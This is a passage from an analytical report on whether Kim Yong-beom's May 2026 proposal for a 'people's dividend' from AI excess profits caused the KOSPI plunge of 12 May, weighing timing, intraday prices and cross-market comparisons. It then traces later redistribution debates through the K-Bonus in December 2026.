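Here *β* is how much the share usually moves when the market moves 1%, and *α* is its average return on days when the market is flat. Suppose *α* is zero and *β* is 1.2. If the market falls 2%, the share should fall 2.4%. If the share falls 5% instead, its abnormal return is −2.6%.

The researcher then compares that number with the share's abnormal returns on ordinary days. If those have a standard deviation (a measure of their typical size) of 1%, a fall of 2.6% is very unlikely to be chance. If the standard deviation is 2%, a move that large, up or down, happens on about one day in five, and the news may not have caused the fall.

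The effect of news on Samsung and SK hynix is harder to isolate by subtracting the market's movement, because the two companies make up 44% of the KOSPI. Suppose fear of a tax cut both share prices by 5% and left all others unchanged. The KOSPI would fall 2.2%, and subtracting that would leave a fall of only 2.8%, which misses almost half of the damage. Comparing the chipmakers with the rest of the market is better. If the news hurt every South Korean share, even that comparison would fail, and the researcher would need foreign markets as a benchmark.

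Short windows help because they leave less time for unrelated news, but a window of a few minutes is only useful if it starts at the right minute.

### When the news reached investors

South Koreans could read about Kim's post before the market opened. The Asia Business Daily published a long article about it on 12 May. The article doesn't show a time of day, but a number in its web address suggests that it went online at 7:39 a.m. Its headline included the phrase "National Dividend for AI Excess Profits", which is very close to the wording that the presidential office later objected to in Bloomberg's coverage.

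| Time in Seoul | Event |
|---|---|
| Night of 11 May | Kim publishes his post |
| 7:39 a.m., probably | Asia Business Daily reports it |
| 9:00 a.m. | Trading begins, with the KOSPI up 1.68% |
| About 10 a.m. | Heavy selling starts |
| Unknown | Bloomberg's first headline |
| Unknown, during trading | Kim's clarification |
| 4:01 p.m. | Financial News mentions foreign reports of a feared chip tax |
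| 5:20 p.m., probably | Report of the "personal opinion" statement |

If the 7:39 time is right, South Korean investors had access to the alarming version of the proposal for more than an hour and still paid record prices for both chipmakers. That is evidence against the view that the words "excess profits" were enough to cause a rush to sell.

The post may have hurt share prices even though the market opened higher. The Asia Business Daily attributes the early gains to strong American chip shares and hopes for the AI rally. If those would have lifted the KOSPI by 2.5% on their own, the post could have reduced that gain by 0.8 percentage points without anyone noticing.

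The same objection applies to some of the rival explanations. According to Reuters' *South Koreas KOSPI falls sharply on profit taking near 8000 level*, the authorities had issued a rare warning on Monday against taking too much risk. Investors knew about that before Tuesday's opening too, and they bought anyway. Reuters attributed the fall to profit-taking prompted by uncertainty over the Middle East. Huh Jae-hwan, an analyst at Eugene Investment Securities, told the agency that the uncertainty had made underlying pressure to take profits "explode" after a 60% rise in the index since late March, but he did not say what had changed at 10 a.m.

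Public accounts of the day don't give the exact time of Bloomberg's first headline. The version on Bloomberg Tax is timed at 4:16 p.m. UTC, which was 1:16 a.m. on Wednesday in Seoul, almost ten hours after the market closed. It is marked as a second update, so Bloomberg had already published at least two versions. Foreign reports about a feared chip tax were out by 4:01 p.m. Seoul time, when Financial News described them in its closing article. Lim's 1:43 p.m. article for the same outlet covered the plunge without mentioning Kim. The explanation may not yet have reached Seoul's market reporters, though a short market update can easily leave one out.

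The Asia Business Daily reports that Bloomberg first ran its headline about a dividend from AI profits and only "subsequently" connected the story with the fall in chip shares. An English headline about the proposal may therefore have appeared before the shares fell, but the newspaper gives no times.

Razomua.media gives a more exact time, reporting that news of the post began spreading at around 10 a.m. It cites no source, misspells Kim's name and mistakes the day's high for the opening level. Its writer may have assumed that the news spread when prices fell.

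The exact time of Kim's clarification is also unknown. Newsquawk published it as a headline without a time. Bloomberg places it after the day's low and before the close, a window of several hours.

### If foreign investors waited for English headlines

A defender of the redistribution account can answer the timing objection by pointing to sellers abroad, who may have learned of Kim's post late. *Mixed signals on 'excess profits' sow confusion* (Yoon and Jeon, 2026) reports that the post ran to more than 7,000 characters of Korean. Although it had been public all night, a fund manager in London or Singapore might well have heard of it only when an English headline appeared the next morning, so the news would still have been new to that manager at 10 a.m.

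Investors sometimes react to old news as if it were new. *Contagious Speculation and a Cure for Cancer*, a 2001 paper by the economists Gur Huberman and Tomer Regev, describes how shares in EntreMed, a small biotech company, rose from about $12 to about $52 in one day in 1998 after a front-page *New York Times* article about a possible cancer treatment. Scientists and newspapers had reported the treatment more than five months earlier.

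This reply would support the government's account more than that of Kim's critics. If foreign investors sold because of a headline, its wording mattered, and a headline about "AI profits" could have frightened them when an accurate one would not have. But the government is right only if the misleading headline also came before the plunge. If Bloomberg's first report appeared at 10:30, it could have deepened the fall but not started it. Bloomberg's later headline about Korea roiling the market came after the plunge.

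Foreigners' trades that day also weaken the reply. They had already sold a net 2.0 trillion won of KOSPI shares by 9:55, which means many of them had a reason to sell that did not depend on a headline at 10. They were also buying shares in smaller companies on the KOSDAQ, a net 269 billion won by 1:30 p.m., according to Lim, and another 240 billion by the close. Investors who had lost confidence in South Korean policy would presumably have sold small technology companies too. But the purchases were less than a tenth of what foreigners sold on the KOSPI, and different funds may have made them.

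It is also hard to blame one outlet for the wording. Reuters wrote that Kim wanted "excess earnings in the era of AI" redistributed to all citizens, but did not list his idea among the causes of the fall. In the passage that Yoon and Jeon quote, Kim defined "national dividend" as the principle for institutionalising excess profit. A careful reporter translating that definition would have written something close to the headline the presidential office complained about.

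### Did the chipmakers fall more than other shares?

A new tax on chip profits should hurt chipmakers much more than banks or shipyards. By the close, Samsung and SK hynix had fallen 2.33% on average. Since they make up 44% of the KOSPI, the return on all the other shares together was:

(−2.29 + 0.44 × 2.33) / 0.56 ≈ −2.3%

Shares in the two chipmakers and all other shares fell by almost the same amount. If fear of a chip tax had caused the whole fall and affected only the chipmakers, their shares would have fallen 5.2% and the others would not have fallen at all.

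This result depends on how much the chipmakers usually move with other shares. If they normally move 1.3% for every 1% move in other shares, they should have lost about 2.9%, but they lost less. If they normally move only 0.8%, they should have lost 1.8%, and the tax could account for the remaining half a percentage point or so of their fall, which is roughly a tenth of the KOSPI's loss that day.

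The full day is not the best window, because it includes the morning's gains. Good news for chips before 10 a.m. could have hidden a tax scare after it. The same calculation is possible for shorter periods, using the prices that Financial News reported during the session:

| Period on 12 May | Samsung and SK hynix, average | All other KOSPI shares |
|---|---|---|
| Monday's close to 9:55 a.m. | +1.4% | +1.2% |
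| 9:55 a.m. to 1:30 p.m. | −3.6% | −3.7% |
| 1:30 p.m. to close | −0.1% | +0.4% |
| Whole day | −2.3% | −2.3% |

The whole plunge happened between 9:55 and 1:30. For a tax on the two companies to explain the market's net loss over those hours, their shares would have had to fall 8.3%. They fell 3.6%, slightly less than the other shares.

This is the best price evidence against the tax explanation, but it has weaknesses. The chipmakers might have fallen much further than other shares at the day's low and recovered by 1:30, in which case the table would not show a real scare. A small effect could also go unnoticed, because gaps of several percentage points can arise for reasons unrelated to a tax. On 15 May, for example, the two companies lost about 8% while the other shares lost about 4.5%.

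More than half of foreigners' net selling on 12 May matched the day's program trades. An investor who fears a chip tax but sells a basket of Korean shares pushes down the prices of car makers and banks along with Samsung. Prices should correct once other investors notice the bargains, but that may take longer than an afternoon.

Equal losses are what one would expect if investors were worried more broadly about South Korean policy, such as whether to trust the shareholder reforms. Samsung C&T, which owns stakes in other Samsung companies, fell 3.76%, and SK Square fell more than twice as much as SK hynix, its main holding. Such companies usually trade for less than their stakes are worth. Some investors had bought them hoping the reforms would narrow the gap, so they had more to lose from doubts about the reforms.

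However, oil and interest rates could have produced much of the same pattern. Financial News (2026) reported that oil prices were rising that day and that long-term bond yields had surged. Power companies burn imported fuel, chemical companies use oil as a raw material, and builders depend on cheap loans. Shares in all of these sectors fell more than the KOSPI, and construction and securities shares were already falling before 10 a.m. Shares in transport companies, which also burn a lot of fuel, rose 0.6%, so oil can't explain every move.

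### Seoul compared with other markets

If investors were selling chip shares everywhere, that could explain Seoul's fall without a South Korean cause. Taiwan is the closest comparison because its market also depends heavily on chip companies, above all TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced processors.

Taiwan's main index rose 0.26% on 12 May, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan shares end up but fall short of 42,000 points* (2026). Electronics companies led the gains after American technology shares rallied overnight. The index passed 42,000 and slipped back for the fourth session in a row, so it too had difficulty staying above a round number. But the gap between its high and low that day was 1.9%, compared with 7.2% in Seoul.

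Taiwan's market opens at 9 a.m. in Taipei, or 10 a.m. in Seoul, almost exactly when the KOSPI turned down. Funds that trade chip shares across the region may wait until both markets are open, so large orders could be expected around then even without a headline. But if those funds had been selling chip shares in general, Taiwan's index should also have fallen sharply, and it was never more than 0.8% below Monday's close.

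A comparison with Taiwan also gives no sign that Kim's post was holding South Korean shares back when the market opened at 9 a.m. Investors in Taiwan had the same good news from New York and no people's dividend to worry about, but shares there rose at most 1.1% above Monday's close that day, while the KOSPI opened 1.68% up.

American chip shares fell by roughly 3% on 12 May, which MUFG Research's *Asia FX Talk*, a bank's daily currency note, attributes to April's inflation figure of 3.8%, the highest in three years. The American government published that figure at 9:30 p.m. Seoul time, six hours after the KOSPI had closed, so the American fall could not have caused Seoul's. Investors in Seoul could not have been reacting to the figure either, though they may have sold because they feared what it would show.

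Shares also rose in Tokyo that day and fell in Sydney and Shanghai, according to *South Korea Financial Markets* (Ahn, 2026), an AP news agency photo caption. These whole-market movements are a poor guide to chip shares. India is a more awkward comparison because it has few chipmakers but imports most of its oil, as South Korea does. MUFG Research reports that India's main index fell 1.8%.

The KOSPI's abnormal return on 12 May depends heavily on the benchmark. It was about −2.5% measured against Taiwan and about −0.5% against India. Taiwan is the better match because, like South Korea, it imports nearly all its oil and its companies do similar work, and because India's market stays open for several hours after Seoul's closes.

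Even a remainder of −2.5% was not unusual for the KOSPI that month. In the six other sessions between 11 and 19 May, the index rose or fell by an average of 3.1%. A proper event study would use the months before the post as its baseline, because the post might have made the later days more turbulent. Still, the closing price on 12 May is unlikely to show which account is right. The intraday plunge was more unusual, because the KOSPI fell 6.3% from its 9:55 level to its low on a morning when Taiwan's market hardly moved.

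The difference between the two markets reversed on 13 May. Taiwan's index fell 1.25%, and TSMC accounted for more than half of the lost points, according to Chang (2026), in *Taiwan Stock Market Falls 523 Points, Closes at 41374 Points*. The KOSPI opened lower after American chip shares fell overnight, but closed 2.63% higher. Over the two days, the KOSPI gained 0.3% and Taiwan's index lost 1.0%.

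A permanent threat to South Korean profits should have made Korean shares lag for longer than a day. The effects of a burst of selling would fade this quickly, as would a misunderstanding once investors had read a better explanation. But South Korea had its own good news on Wednesday, including the report that Nvidia's chief executive was joining Trump's trip to Beijing, so it is unclear how much of the rebound was a correction of Tuesday's fall.

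The press explanation also changed overnight. In Ahn's caption on Tuesday, analysts blamed worries about the AI boom. On Wednesday, AP's *Asian shares trade mixed as AI excitement fades and war worries continue* (2026) linked Tuesday's loss to a senior official's suggestion about redistributing AI windfalls. AP may have learned something new about why investors sold, but Bloomberg's version had been circulating for hours by then.

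### The recovery after Kim's clarification

Bloomberg's strongest evidence is that share prices rose after Kim ruled out a windfall tax. MUFG Research gives the same order of events and adds that an official had called the post Kim's personal view. The official's statement probably came too late to affect share prices that day, since razomua.media places it after the close and the web address of The Asia Business Daily's report on it suggests 5:20 p.m.

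Kim's clarification could have helped the market recover, but he must have spoken before 1:30 p.m. to have caused much of the recovery. The KOSPI gained 210 points between its low and 1:30, and only 11 more by the close. Lim's article, published at 1:43 p.m., reports the smaller loss but doesn't mention a clarification.

Suppose Kim did speak in time, and relief about the tax caused the whole recovery. The KOSPI fell 500 points from its 9:55 level to its low and had regained 221 of them, or 44%, by the close. Something other than a fear he had dispelled must have caused the remaining 279 points of the fall. Investors may not have believed him, may have worried about a later tax that he had not ruled out, or may have been selling for reasons unrelated to him.

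The 44% is an upper limit, because some of the recovery was probably the bargain hunting that Kang Jin-hyuk of Shinhan described. Comparing the chipmakers with other shares in the minutes after Kim spoke could distinguish relief from bargain hunting, because news that there would be no chip tax should have lifted Samsung and SK hynix more than the rest. Bloomberg reported that both rebounded, as Kang relates, but so did the KOSPI. Between 9:55 and 1:30, the two companies did only about 0.1 percentage points better than other shares.

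The Asia Business Daily argues that Bloomberg's explanation is doubtful because losses widened again in the afternoon. The available prices give that argument only limited support. Between 1:30 and the close, Samsung gained 1.5%, Hyundai Motor recovered a loss of about 1.5%, and the securities and construction sectors both trimmed their losses, but SK hynix fell 1.7%. The index may have risen further after 1:30 and then slipped, but most of the market was no weaker at the close than at 1:30.

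Relief about a tax would have helped SK hynix as much as Samsung, so it does not easily explain SK hynix's slide. DigitalToday reports that domestic institutions switched from buying to selling in the afternoon. They had reason to be careful because the American inflation figures were due that night and this was their last chance to sell in regular trading beforehand. SK hynix had also risen much faster than Samsung that month, so it was an obvious share to sell first.

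### Which records could settle the question

Profit-taking explains why foreigners were already selling before 10 a.m. and why so many kinds of shares fell, but not why the KOSPI lost 6% so suddenly while Taiwan's market stayed calm. A frightening headline would explain why the fall was sudden and limited to Seoul. It would not explain why chipmakers and other companies lost equally, or why much of the fall remained after Kim's clarification.

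The government's account has the same strengths and weaknesses as the headline explanation, because in both, investors feared a tax. It fits the next day's recovery better, since a misunderstanding can be cleared up overnight. But it also has to explain why investors bought at the opening when they had probably already seen the Korean headline about excess profits.

Minute-by-minute prices would show whether the chipmakers led the fall or moved with everything else. The exchange has these prices, and Bloomberg and other news services keep the exact times of their headlines. Together with trading records by type of investor, they would allow a proper test:

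| Record | If talk of redistribution frightened investors | If investors were taking profits | If misreporting misled them |
|---|---|---|---|
| First English headline | Just before the plunge | No link with the plunge | Just before the plunge, and wrong about the source of the money |
| Chipmakers in the next few minutes | Fall more than other shares if investors feared a tax, or equally if they had broader fears | No sudden change relative to other shares | Fall more than other shares |
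| Foreigners' selling | Speeds up after the headline | Continues from the opening, perhaps faster near 8,000 | Speeds up after the headline |
| Chipmakers after the clarification | Rise more than other shares if the fear was about a tax | Rise only as much as other shares | Rise more than other shares |

Prices from before 9 a.m. would also be useful. A fund of South Korean shares trades in New York during the Korean night, and Nextrade, South Korea's second stock exchange, opens at 8 a.m. If neither the fund nor shares on Nextrade moved much while the post was spreading in Korean, people who could read the original were probably not very worried by it.

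Even perfect price data could not fully separate fear of Kim's proposal from fear of a misreported version of it, because a fund manager worried about a tax would sell the same shares in either case. Separating the two would require knowing what the sellers had read and whether they would still have sold after reading an accurate headline.

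## How investors responded when the idea returned

If talk of redistribution was enough to frighten investors on 12 May, further talk should have frightened them again. South Korean politicians and officials kept raising it between June and December 2026. Their ideas ranged from a claim on company profits to a cash payment from tax revenue, and none had become law by early December.

### President Lee's press conference on 8 June

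At a press conference on 8 June marking his first year in office, President Lee discussed the bonus dispute at Samsung. He acknowledged that South Koreans had begun to debate how to share companies' excess profits, but he urged caution, according to Yi (2026), in *President urges prudent approach on sharing excess corporate gains*. He said that if South Korea alone shared such profits with the public, "Companies will flee Korea", and foreign high-tech companies would avoid investing there. He wanted governments to discuss the question internationally. Herald Business adds that he compared returning operating profit to raising corporate tax.

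Lee kept excess tax revenue separate from this debate. He wanted to spend it on long-term investment and said repaying the national debt should not come first.

The president proposed no tax, law or payment, and he now gave reasons not to take companies' profits. This could reassure shareholders who had feared a windfall tax in May more than his office's denials could.

The KOSPI nevertheless closed down 8.29%. Samsung lost 10.18% and SK hynix 7.68%, as Choi (2026), in *KOSPI Falls Below 7,500 After All*, reports.

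Most of that fall came before Lee spoke. His office had scheduled the press conference for 10 a.m., according to Financial News' *Will the government take a breather on real estate and prosecution reform?* (2026). The index was already down 8.4% at 9:03, when the exchange halted trading for 20 minutes (Jun, 2026, *KOSPI plunges 8% on concerns over end of chip earnings cycle*). According to The Korea Times' *Seoul shares down over 6% late Monday morning on tech slump* (2026), US chip shares had just posted their biggest one-day percentage drop since March 2020, and a strong US jobs report had raised fears of higher interest rates.

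The rest of the day is harder to interpret. By 11:20 a.m. the KOSPI had narrowed its loss to 6.04%, with Samsung down 6.69% and SK hynix only 3.24%. If the two companies still made up 44% of the index, they lost another 4% on average between then and the close, while other shares lost about 1%. Fear of a chip tax would produce that pattern, but Lee had just argued against taking chipmakers' profits, and the American slump gave investors a separate reason to sell chip shares. Some investors may have heard only that the president was discussing excess profits. But a fall in share prices can't test whether investors feared a tax if it counts as evidence of fear both when the president favours sharing profits and when he warns against it.

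On Tuesday the KOSPI rose 8.18%, Samsung 8.97% and SK hynix 15.91%, according to Business Recorder's *South Korean shares rebound more than 8% as chipmakers jump* (2026). American chip shares had risen 5.6% overnight, and Lee Kyungmin of Daishin Securities attributed the rebound to investors buying after the drop. Over the two days SK hynix gained 7% and Samsung lost 2%, although a threat to chip profits should have hurt both.

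Lee was also less consistent than his press conference suggested. Around that time, he told *The Economist* that using part of the excess profits to fund a form of basic income could be "one of the very useful policy options" (Jung, 2026, *Should chip tax bonanza be shared with workers, society?*). He added that this might require overhauling the tax system. The interview offered investors more signs of a future windfall tax than most of what Kim Yong-beom wrote in May.

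### Social solidarity wages

Lee's warning was partly a response to his labour minister, Kim Young-hoon, who had called for discussion of a "social solidarity wage". This would give part of the excess gains to workers outside the big chipmakers, such as their subcontractors' employees. Supporters hope to narrow the pay gap between large and small companies.

This would cost shareholders money, unlike a people's dividend paid from excess tax revenue. Suppose Samsung and SK hynix had to give 5% of their pre-tax profits to other companies' workers every year and could deduct the payments from taxable income. Their after-tax profits would also fall by 5%. If investors were certain this would happen, the KOSPI should fall by about 2.2%.

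Investors had little reason to be certain, because the labour ministry had planned a public forum but there was no bill. Kim Gi-seung, an economist at Pusan National University, told Jung that current law does not allow a third party to decide how much a company's workers should get. The Korea Enterprises Federation, an employers' group, told its members that the distribution of profits should not be a subject of collective bargaining. Union leaders wanted to bargain over it and to include subcontractors' workers. Other critics asked why the government should single out chipmakers when oil refiners also had windfalls in earlier booms.

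The minister made his argument at the International Labour Organization's conference in Geneva on 10 June, saying that the benefits of AI should reach all countries and workers. The KOSPI fell 4.52% that day and was down as much as 6.86% during trading, according to Financial News (2026).

However, the Seoul market closed at 3:30 p.m., which was 8:30 a.m. in Geneva, so investors could not have been reacting to the speech unless the minister spoke very early or his ministry released the text in advance. They could react on 11 June, when the index opened almost 3% lower but closed up 0.43%. The Korea Times' *Seoul shares close higher as AI woes ease amid Middle East uncertainties* (2026) attributes the recovery to strong chip exports and mentions the war with Iran as the remaining worry.

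### Kim Yong-beom's speech on 24 June

The closest thing to a repeat of 12 May came on 24 June, the day after the KOSPI fell 9.99%, its largest drop ever in points (Financial News, 2026). Kim Yong-beom, still the president's policy chief, spoke to the Kwanhun Club, an association of senior journalists. *South Korea Urged to Invest Aggressively in AI Infrastructure for Future Growth* (IANS, 2026) reports that much of his speech was about electricity, land and a possible new chip cluster outside the capital region. But he also said that the country needed to discuss how to use excess tax revenue and share the fruits of growth. He added that AI could make a country rich without benefiting everyone equally.

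At about 12:03 p.m. the KOSPI dropped to 8,080.99, 1.5% below the previous day's close. *重申利益共享！韩国总统政策首席称AI时代需研究如何分配增长红利* (2026), a short item on the Chinese financial website 金融界, reported that some unnamed analysts attributed the intraday fall to Kim's remarks.

The order of events is again uncertain. The IANS article's time stamp suggests it appeared at about 12:55 p.m. in Seoul, almost an hour after the low, but South Korean reporters could easily have published Kim's remarks sooner. The Chinese item went online at 2:48 p.m. Seoul time, after the fall it explained was over. The KOSPI was already up 1.15% at 1:42 p.m., according to Asia Business Daily's *KOSPI Rebounds After Intraday Dip... Samsung Electronics Up, SK hynix Down* (2026).

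Samsung's shares had been strong since the morning while SK hynix's were weak, although a threat to share out chip profits should have hurt both companies. Kim (2026), in *KOSPI Rebounds 3% After Market Plunge… SamsungElectronics Closes Up 10%*, reports that the KOSPI closed up about 3.3% and Samsung almost 10% because investors hoped Samsung would buy back 90 trillion won of its shares. Investors who expected such a large buyback were evidently not very worried that the government would take the money first.

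A 1.5% dip the morning after a 10% crash needs little explanation. The index then rose another 5.42% on 25 June, which Asia Business Daily's *KOSPI Rebounds 5%... KOSDAQ Drops Over 2%* (2026) attributes to excellent results from the American memory maker Micron.

On both the May and June days, Kim had talked about sharing the gains from AI, and the index fell around midday or shortly before and then recovered. Bloomberg credited the May recovery to his clarification, but the index recovered in June with no reported clarification, so the May recovery might have happened without one too.

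### The Future Response Fund

While politicians argued about profits, the government was deciding what to do with the tax revenue. Finance Minister Koo Yun-cheol said in late May that he planned to put the excess revenue into a sovereign wealth fund, and the planning ministry was working on its own fund. President Lee introduced the Future Response Fund in July. The government announced the fund's size in early September, along with the proposed 2027 budget (Yoo, 2026, *Unanswered questions on Future Response Fund*).

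The fund's money comes from existing taxes. The government compares expected revenue with the trend of the previous ten years and counts the amount above it, 162.3 trillion won. This measure is wider than excess tax revenue, which is the amount collected above the budget. Suppose trend revenue is 100 trillion won, the government budgets for 140 trillion, and it collects 150 trillion. Excess tax revenue is then 10 trillion won, but the amount above the trend is 50 trillion.

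The published figures for what happens to the money don't quite match:

| Item | Trillion won |
|---|---|
| Revenue above the ten-year trend | 162.3 |
| Spending on four priority areas in 2027, in the September plan | 45.4 |
| Reduction in new government borrowing | 12.5 |
| Planned 2027 spending, as reported in December | 38.97 |
| Reserves, as reported in December | About 129 |

Subtracting the September plan's spending and debt reduction from the total leaves 104.4 trillion won, which fits the "more than 100 trillion" of spare money in *‘K보너스’ 던지고 한발 뺀 김민석… 미래기금 믿고 추경카드 염두 뒀나* (Lee Hee-kyung, 2026). The December figures in *Chip boom, shrinking incomes* (Kim Bo-kyoung, 2026) add up to 168 trillion won, so some items were probably counted differently. On any of these figures, the government would save well over half of the money.

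The priority areas are young people, new industries, regional development, and education and training. But the National Assembly's budget office found that nearly half of the 45.4 trillion won would go to recurring programmes, including child allowances, a savings scheme for young people, and a basic income for farming and fishing communities, according to The Korea Herald's *Future fund's misuse* (2026). In May, Kim Yong-beom had listed that basic income as a possible use of the people's dividend, along with assets for young people and debt repayment. By the autumn, much of what he had suggested was therefore in the government's budget under a different name.

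The newspaper called the fund a "piggy bank" and objected to grants of 1 million won for newlyweds and 5.67 billion won for ministers' and vice-ministers' residences. It also complained about weak oversight. Local governments could keep money they had not spent, and the central government could increase spending on a project by up to 30% without asking parliament, compared with the usual limit of 20%.

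Yoo's more basic objection was that the comparison with an oil fund was strained, because an oil field produces for decades while a chip boom might end within a few years. He also argued that the government had designed, without serious open debate, a fund that might exceed 200 trillion won. The short life of a boom is a good reason not to start permanent programmes, but it is also a reason to save most of the money, as the plan does.

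The fund cost shareholders nothing directly, and it could help them by paying for infrastructure and reducing government borrowing. Their one reason to worry was that a government with new permanent commitments might look to the chipmakers for money after the boom. The reserves make this concern less urgent. If the recurring programmes cost about 22 trillion won a year, reserves of 129 trillion won could pay for them for almost six years with no new revenue.

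The market's response to any of this is hard to identify. The KOSPI fell 22% in July, the month Lee introduced the fund, and ended the month at 6,595.45, according to Fortune (2026). But other bad news could easily explain that fall. News of the fund also came out gradually between May and September, so there was no single day on which investors would have reacted to it. A slow loss of confidence would be nearly impossible to separate from everything else that affected chip shares that summer.

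### Kim Yong-beom's resignation

Kim offered to resign on 31 August and Lee accepted the next day. He had been policy chief for about 15 months.

The Korea Times' *Presidential chief of staff for policy resigns amid criticism on economic policies* (2026) gives two main reasons for the pressure on Kim. He was known to have guided the introduction of the single-company leveraged funds, on which many individual investors had lost money. He had also faced a backlash over a tax proposal that critics thought unfair to people who own one home but live elsewhere. Hwang's *The Blue House Also Undergoes a Shake-up* (2026) reports that Na Kyung-won, the opposition lawmaker, put the public's losses on the funds at 54 trillion won and demanded Kim's resignation.

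Lee had replaced six ministers on 30 August but kept Kim, which made the criticism worse. On the day Kim offered to resign, a Realmeter poll put Lee's approval rating at 38.9%, his first below 40% in the pollster's surveys. A presidential official called the departure a routine change. Kim wrote that it was time to "let the next people do their part" (Financial News, 2026, *Chief Secretary for Policy Kim Yong-beom resigns*).

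Neither The Korea Times nor Financial News' *Kim Yong-beom abruptly resigns as presidential policy chief* (2026) lists the people's dividend among the reasons for Kim's resignation. He stayed in his job for more than three months after the May post, so there is no good reason to think he lost it because of the dividend.

### The K-Bonus

On 30 November, Kim Min-seok, the leader of the ruling Democratic Party, wrote on Facebook that it was time to consider using excess tax revenue for something like a "people's dividend or K-Bonus", with real incomes falling and domestic demand weak. Edaily immediately compared this with the earlier people's dividend proposal by Kim Yong-beom, whom it now called the former policy chief.

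Kim Min-seok had a stronger case about households than anyone could have made in May. Kim Bo-kyoung reports that real household income fell 2.1% in the third quarter from a year earlier, and that retail sales fell 4.2% in October alone. Yoo (2026) reports in *Drunk on chip boom, policies pull apart in South Korea* that the central bank expected the economy to grow 3.9% in 2026 but private consumption only 1.8%.

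He did not name an amount. The figure of roughly 150,000 won (about $114) per person comes from analysts, who considered what the government could pay if the Future Response Fund let it redirect 20% of the planned 38.97 trillion won of spending. That would provide about 7.8 trillion won. By comparison, Samsung had just paid its shareholders about 30 trillion won in dividends.

Rhie Sang-min of the Fiscal Reform Institute told Kim Bo-kyoung that the government couldn't use the 20% rule to pay the K-Bonus. The rule lets the government adjust programmes already in the fund's spending plan, and the K-Bonus isn't one of them. A higher limit, such as the 30% The Korea Herald describes, wouldn't change that. The government could move the fund's reserves into its general account, but it would still need parliament to approve a supplementary budget before paying anyone.

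On 1 December, Lee Hee-kyung wrote that parliament was so close to finishing the 2027 budget that adding a new cash programme was almost impossible. Parliament had also not yet passed the law creating the fund. A supplementary budget in early 2027 was possible in theory, and Kwon Chil-seung, the party's policy chief, hinted at one on 3 December.

The opposition called the payment an attempt to buy votes. Park Choong-kwon, now speaking for the People Power Party, described it as "a bill sent to future generations" and pointed out that the central bank had just raised its interest rate to 3.25% to contain inflation. The *Segye Ilbo*, a conservative daily, accused the ruling party of a chronic addiction to public spending in the editorial *與대표 “국민배당” 운운… 고질적 재정중독 걱정스럽다* (2026).

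Even without a new tax, the K-Bonus could hurt share prices by raising inflation, which might lead to higher interest rates. But a single payment of 150,000 won is only about 0.3% of the $40,000 in annual national income per person that Kim Yong-beom had cited in June, so it would probably not change interest rates much.

Share prices rose. Park Seo-young (2026) reported Kim Min-seok's post in *김민석 "내수 부진에 초과세수 활용한 '국민배당·K-보너스' 검토할 때"* at 11:14 a.m. on 30 November. About an hour later, stock futures were rising so quickly that the exchange suspended program buying for five minutes. Samsung closed up 7.04% and SK hynix 11.44%.

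| Date | Discussion of the K-Bonus | KOSPI close | Change | Foreigners' net buying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 November | None yet | 4,915.68 | +4.34% | 1.13 trillion won |
| 30 November | Kim Min-seok suggests it | 5,221.17 | +6.21% | 2.87 trillion won |
| 1 December | He steps back from it | 5,284.58 | +1.21% | 0.93 trillion won |
| 2 December | Opposition attacks it | About 5,349 | +1.2% | Net buyers |
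| 3 December | He defends it | 5,518.27 | +3.17% | 0.74 trillion won |

(The close for 2 December is worked out from the next day's gain.)

The K-Bonus almost certainly didn't cause the rally. Financial regulators held an emergency meeting on 30 November and agreed to expand a 10.76 trillion won fund for supporting the stock market. *Seoul stocks surge more than 6% on foreign buying, stabilization fund hopes* (Jun, 2026) attributes the rally to that decision and to foreign buying. Hopes for the fund had already lifted the KOSPI on the previous trading day (Lee Hyo-jin, 2026, *KOSPI surges over 4%, Kosdaq gains top 8%*). On 1 December, record exports also encouraged investors, with chip exports up 264.9% from a year earlier (Lee Hyo-jin, 2026, *KOSPI extends 4-day winning streak as strong chip exports lift investor sentiment*).

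Kim Min-seok's return to the subject on 3 December had no visible effect on the market. That morning he defended the proposal, citing the state's role in the chip boom and the public's contribution to it, according to Insight's *김민석, 반도체 초과세수 국민배당 제안에 비판 쏟아지자 재반박* (2026). Jang Dong-hyuk, the opposition leader, called it populism. The KOSPI rose through the session, and foreign investors were net buyers for the fifth day running.

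The chipmakers' gains on 30 November are more informative than the rise in the index. The same 44% weight as before implies that Samsung and SK hynix rose about five percentage points more than other South Korean shares that day. Hopes for a market support fund could explain the general rise, and perhaps why the shares that had fallen most rose most. But if many investors had thought the K-Bonus would lead to a tax on chip profits, they would hardly have favoured chipmakers that day.

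Kim Min-seok also had more political power than a presidential aide. He led the party with a majority in parliament, and he openly suggested payments to citizens, which Kim Yong-beom had not specifically done. If investors had feared any form of redistribution, the K-Bonus should have worried them more.

### Why the later dates are a weak test

These events are too few, and the market was too turbulent, to rule out a modest effect. From 5 to 11 June the KOSPI moved by an average of 5.4% a day, so a scare that cost shareholders 1% would have been undetectable.

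Averaging over several events only partly helps. Suppose the KOSPI's daily moves have a standard deviation of 4%, and that there are five dates with no other important news. The average of the five moves then has a standard deviation of about 1.8% (4% divided by the square root of five). Talk of redistribution would have to lower the index by about 3.5% each time before a researcher could confidently distinguish the effect from chance. The KOSPI's whole loss on 12 May was 2.29%, so the test would probably miss a reaction that large even if it happened on all five dates. In reality, all the later dates also had other important news.

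After the dispute over Kim Yong-beom's post in May and Lee's warning in June, investors were also more likely to know the difference between excess tax revenue and excess profits. Kim Min-seok wrote about excess tax revenue from the start. Investors were therefore responding to a dividend they understood, whereas some of them may not have understood the one proposed in May. The calm in November is compatible with the government's claim that misreporting caused the damage in May, and also with the view that Kim Yong-beom's own wording caused it.

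News is also less surprising when it is repeated. If the May post had persuaded investors that there was a 10% chance of a windfall tax, share prices would already reflect that risk. Repeating the idea would lower prices further only if it made investors think the tax was more likely.

Finally, investors had much less profit to protect by the time of the K-Bonus. Lee Kyungmin calculated that the KOSPI had fallen as much as 40% from its peak, Samsung 45% and SK hynix 54% (Lee Yeon-woo, 2026, *KOSPI rises for 6th day to hit 5,500*). If Kim Yong-beom's post mattered in May because it gave nervous investors an excuse to cash in large gains, the same words could not have had the same effect in November, when many of those gains were gone.
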